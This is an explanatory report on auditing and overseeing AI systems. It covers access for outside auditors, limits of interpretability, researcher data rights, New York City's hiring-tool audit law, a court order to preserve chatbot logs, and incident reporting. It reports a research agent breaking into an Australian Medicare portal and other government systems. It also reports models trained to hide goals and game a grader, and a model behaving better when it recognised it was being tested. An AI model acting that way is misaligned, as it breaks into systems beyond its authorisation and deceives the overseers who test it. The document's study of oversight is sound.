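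In the same study, the researchers could also reduce the bias, but only in models whose internals they could access. They found the directions in these models' internal activity that corresponded to race and gender, and neutralised them while the models ran. That reduced the gap to less than 2.5% in every case. An outsider with only an account for a commercial chatbot could have measured the bias but not removed it this way.

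Documents and data can show how a system came to behave as it does. Amsterdam spent years building Smart Check, a system meant to flag welfare applications for investigation. The city gave unusually deep access to journalists from Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*, who published their findings in 2025. An early version had wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background too often, so the developers adjusted the training data. In a trial on real applications, the corrected version wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women too often instead, and the city dropped the system. Someone who had only queried the final version would have found the bias against Dutch nationals without learning that it came from an attempt to correct an earlier bias.

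Few affected people get this kind of access. Union officials in New South Wales may eventually be able to require help with inspecting software at work, but most people rely on an authority. The AI Act lets authorities see the documentation and training data for high-risk systems, and the source code if other checks prove insufficient. The AI Office can also request access to general-purpose models, including their source code.

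In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) compared different kinds of access to a model. They trained a model to exploit the known quirks of an automated grader, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, and to conceal that this was its aim. Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed.

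The result supports deeper access, but it doesn't show which part of that access mattered. The successful teams had both the data and the internals, and searching the data was one of their main methods. One team's failure is weak evidence that querying can't work.

*AuditBench* (2026) tested this on a larger scale. Researchers trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours, such as loyalty to a particular country, and not to admit to them. An AI agent then investigated each model with various tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that generated many different requests and analysed the answers. Some tools that worked well by themselves didn't help the agent. For a patients' group with a small budget, a large and varied set of test requests may be a better first demand than access to a model's internals.

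### What interpretability can't yet establish

Researchers who look inside a model typically search for patterns of activity that correspond to a concept, such as "illness", then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see how the output changes. This can reveal things that the model's answers do not show. When Anthropic suppressed patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were linked to recognising a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Some of its good behaviour in tests therefore seems to have depended on recognising that it was being tested.

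Methods for examining a model's internal workings give an incomplete picture. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how a model reached particular answers. The researchers got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the requests they tried, and even then explained only part of what the model had done. Understanding how the model handled one short request could take hours, and a hospital's chatbot might answer thousands of longer ones a day.

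An inspector can sometimes show that a model relies on a piece of information, but can't yet show that it never will. Suppose the nurses' specialist finds no sign that the forecasting model relies on individual sick-leave records. The model might not use the records, or it might represent them in a way the specialist's tools don't detect. If the nurses want certainty, the hospital would do better to keep the records out of the system and let the specialist check the inputs.

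Interpretability access is still worth asking for when the stakes are high and querying has found something nobody can explain. It is easier to get when a product uses an open-weight model, because anyone can download the model's internals. The hospital or developer would only have to name the model and provide any changes made to it.

### What researchers and outside testers have obtained

Civil society's best-established right to data comes from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Article 40 covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply for internal data through a national regulator, usually Ireland's because most of the large platforms have their European base there. The regulator checks that the researcher is independent of commercial interests, can protect the data,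 and is studying a serious risk to society in the EU. It then sends the platform a request. If the platform objects that the data would reveal trade secrets or create a security problem, the regulator decides.

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, only researchers have a right to a ruling on their requests for data. A woman who finds a fake nude image of herself on X can't use this right to learn how many others Grok has made, though a university team could apply to study the question and might find the answer months later. Article 40 also doesn't cover a stand-alone chatbot unless the European Commission designates it as a large platform or search engine.

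A simpler part of the article gives researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, access to data that is already public on a platform. The Commission first enforced it in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act. One was obstructing researchers, partly through terms of service that banned them from collecting public data independently. The others were misleading account verification and a poor archive of advertisements, so only part of the fine was for obstructing researchers. X has challenged the fine in court.

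A tester who tries to get dangerous advice out of a chatbot without the developer's permission usually breaks the terms of service, and the developer can suspend her account or threaten to sue. In 2024 more than 350 researchers and others signed an open letter asking developers for a *safe harbour*, a promise not to punish testing in good faith. Later that year the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a copyright exemption for this kind of research, reasoning that the obstacles came mainly from the companies' control of their platforms.

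In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) made broader proposals, including a standard form for reporting which version failed, how to reproduce the failure and whom it could hurt. Companies would accept reports of any serious flaw, not only security holes, and would protect the people who sent them. A central body would pass each report on to other developers, because a trick that works on one model often works on others.

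The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gave testers some of this in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to give enough independent evaluators free access to their riskiest models. Each company selects its evaluators using criteria it publishes, and promises not to retaliate against them if they follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. It can delay publication of their findings, normally by no more than 30 working days. The code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused.

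These measures do little for someone who notices a harm but isn't a researcher. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Needed*, Karine Gentelet (2024) calls for an "early warning system" based on citizens' experiences, because lists of high-risk uses cover only the dangers regulators have thought of. She suggests that Canada strengthen its privacy commissioner's powers to review public-sector AI, including by auditing datasets, and give people better access to the courts. A standard flaw report could serve the same purpose if companies had to accept and answer reports from patients and nurses.

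### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated tools to hire or promote people unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups. If it recommends 30% of the men who apply and 21% of the women, the women's *impact ratio* is 21 divided by 30, or 0.7. A ratio below 0.8 deserves investigation under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the employer can publish the 0.7 and keep using the tool unless another law forbids it.

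For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for audits and notices from 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%). Companies later published more audits, and at least 116 were public by November 2024.

The students couldn't show that any of the other employers were breaking the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives its output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. The employer decides whether its use meets any of these conditions. If two shops rented the same software to rank applicants, one that gave the ranking 60% of the weight would need an audit, while one that gave the ranking 30% and the interview 40% wouldn't. Applicants couldn't tell the two apart from the online form, which would be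 the same at both.

The study calls this *null compliance*. Outsiders can count the employers that comply, but can't tell how many of the others were required to. An employer with no published audit might have no such tool, might have posted the report where nobody could find it, or might never have heard of the law. The city keeps no central register of audits, and an employer can send the notice by email or post instead of publishing it.

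Some employers may also have had an audit done and hidden the result. The maximum penalty of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination suit could cost much more. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, lawyers may advise a client that ignoring the law is less risky than publishing evidence for such a suit. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. That could mean that the tools were fair, that employers left biased tools unaudited, or that they published only favorable results.

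Even a published audit may be shallow. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers rent their tools, and *Null Compliance* notes that neither they nor their auditors typically have direct access to the developer's training data or the workings of the software. The city has authority over employers within its borders but not over a developer in another state.

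The New York State Comptroller reviewed how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The officials had not consulted the city's own technology office.

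The city mostly waited for complaints, which were unlikely to reach it. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, 75% never reached the right department. 100 Percent Bronx (2025), which reposted the comptroller's newsletter, adds that applicants often don't know that AI has screened them. If a notice is their only way to find out about the tool, they can't complain when it is missing. The city has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, asking employers to demonstrate their tools.

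An applicant who does discover the tool has few options. The law doesn't let her sue. The employer must tell her how to ask for another selection process, but it doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it, for example because she is disabled. The published audit won't explain her rejection either, because it contains only rates for whole groups.

*Pramana* (2026) argues that an applicant or her auditor needs a record of what the tool concluded about her, and from which source, to contest a decision. It proposes building such records into AI systems. It also cites an estimate that applicant-tracking software screens out 27 million qualified American workers, including people with disabilities and people who took time off to care for someone. Local Law 144's audits don't measure either group, so a tool could reject every applicant with a two-year gap in her CV and still have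 a good impact ratio.

The city could fix much of the null compliance by requiring every employer above a certain size to file a short annual statement, even if it uses no such tool. A missing statement would then be a visible violation, and regulators could investigate false ones. The statement should name the software and say how much weight the employer gives it. Applicants could then compare the two shops, and a regulator could ask why so many employers had chosen a weight just below the threshold.

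### When a log exposes its users

A scheduler's full log contains some information about the nurses' private lives, while a general chatbot's may include its users' medical worries, marital problems and business plans. A lawsuit in New York showed that those users have little control over the log once a court demands it.

The New York Times had sued OpenAI for using its articles without permission. The newspaper wanted evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced them, and was concerned that OpenAI was deleting conversations that might contain that evidence. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, but it now had to keep conversations that users thought they had erased. The order covered the free and paid consumer versions of ChatGPT, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or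 business customers with an agreement that OpenAI would store nothing.

The court turned away users who asked to be heard in the case. OpenAI made their privacy argument in opposing the order, but as a company facing a copyright claim, it also had its own reasons for not wanting to keep the evidence. A district judge upheld the order in June.

The two sides agreed that autumn to end OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations, and Wang approved the agreement in October. The duty had stopped on 26 September, except for certain accounts that the news organisations had identified. The conversations OpenAI had already saved remained available for the case.

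In November Wang ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld the order in January 2026. Someone who describes her rare illness, her job and her village may still be easy to recognise, even with her name removed. The news organisations' lawyers must keep the sample confidential, but none of the people in it agreed to be included.

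A compulsory audit log would create the same store of conversations as the preservation order, though nobody had demanded that order as a safeguard for users. A court could order the company to hand the log over. Anyone who demands a log should therefore also demand limits on what it contains, how long the company keeps it and who can read it. German courts have reached a similar conclusion about records of employees' work.

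One solution for a chatbot is to log what the system did without storing the text of the conversation. The log would include the time, the model version, any refusal, the filter that caused it, and a hash of the text. The novelist would keep her own chapter. If she complained, she could send it in, and the company could use the hash to confirm that it was the text the filter had blocked.

This doesn't work when the user causes the harm. A man who makes a fake nude image of a colleague won't save the evidence for her. In cases like this, a company needs to keep the text and image long enough for her to find out and complain, but it could limit this to conversations that its filters have flagged. The filters will flag some innocent people too, so the company should delete their conversations once a reviewer has cleared them.

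### Who must hear about an incident

OpenAI had records of an agent breaking into an Australian government website in June 2026, but the government didn't hear about it until September. Someone had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes how the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

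| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal (it was already 19 June in Australia) |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has documented the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email during a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and tells the national cyber security agency |
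| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |

For about 55 of the 84 days between the breach and the email, OpenAI appears not to have known what its agent had done. It found out while reviewing billions of past test and training runs. A strict deadline for reporting incidents would not have shortened those 55 days, because such deadlines usually start when a company becomes aware of the problem. Shortening them would have required a person or program to read the logs as they came in.

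OpenAI chose to wait the remaining 29 days. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company said it wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account. It has since said that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. During those weeks, anyone else who discovered the weakness the agent had found may have been able to use it.

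Existing laws on other kinds of incident set much shorter deadlines, though they would not necessarily have covered this breach.

| Rule | Deadline after the company becomes aware | Counted from 12 August |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, for breaches of personal data | 72 hours | 15 August |
| EU code of practice, for serious cybersecurity breaches involving a general-purpose model | 5 days | 17 August |
| California's law on frontier AI, for critical safety incidents | 15 days | 27 August |
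| What OpenAI did | 29 days | 10 September |

How a law defines an incident matters as much as its reporting deadlines. California's law mostly concerns incidents that injure people or greatly increase the risk of a catastrophe, so it would probably not cover an agent copying files from a statistics website. The law also lets members of the public report incidents to the state, a feature that other governments could copy.

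A developer should tell the owner of the damaged system first, within a day or so, because only the owner can fix the security flaw. OpenAI sent its warning to an address for tip-offs from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours, so a developer should also have to keep trying until a person replies. A regulator needs to know soon afterwards, since the same agent may have entered other organisations' systems. In this case the agent had reached four Australian government systems.

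The company or agency should tell people whose data the agent may have seen as soon as it has good reason to think they are at risk. Telling every Medicare patient in August would have alarmed millions of people about records that, as far as anyone knows, the agent never opened. But the company whose agent broke in shouldn't alone decide not to tell them. A regulator could make that decision within a fixed time and publish its reasons once the security flaw is fixed.

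Australia's plans mostly concern reporting to the government. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into OpenAI's breach. One was to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government intends to introduce a bill in 2027 and set up a regulator. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) adds that developers would have to report "misaligned behavior", meaning AI conduct that conflicts with the developers' intentions, so they may have to report incidents in which nobody was hurt.

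The regulator could penalise companies that fail to report quickly or refuse independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Australia's AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find enough qualified people. New York's experience suggests the concern is justified, since officials there missed most of the possible problems in audits that employers had already published.

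Another recommendation is to explore legal protection for developers and others who report incidents and near misses. The recommendation mentions Australia's "limited use" rules, which restrict how the government can use what companies tell it about cyber attacks. This protection should produce more reports, because companies would have less to fear from reporting honestly. It could also keep information from the people affected. A sensible compromise would bar the use of reports to punish the companies that made them, but let the regulator publish what happened and which safeguards the companies have promised.

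Australians learned many of the details only in late November, when the minister responsible for Services Australia released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request. The government has published the review's recommendations but not its findings, and the prime minister suggested this was for national security reasons.
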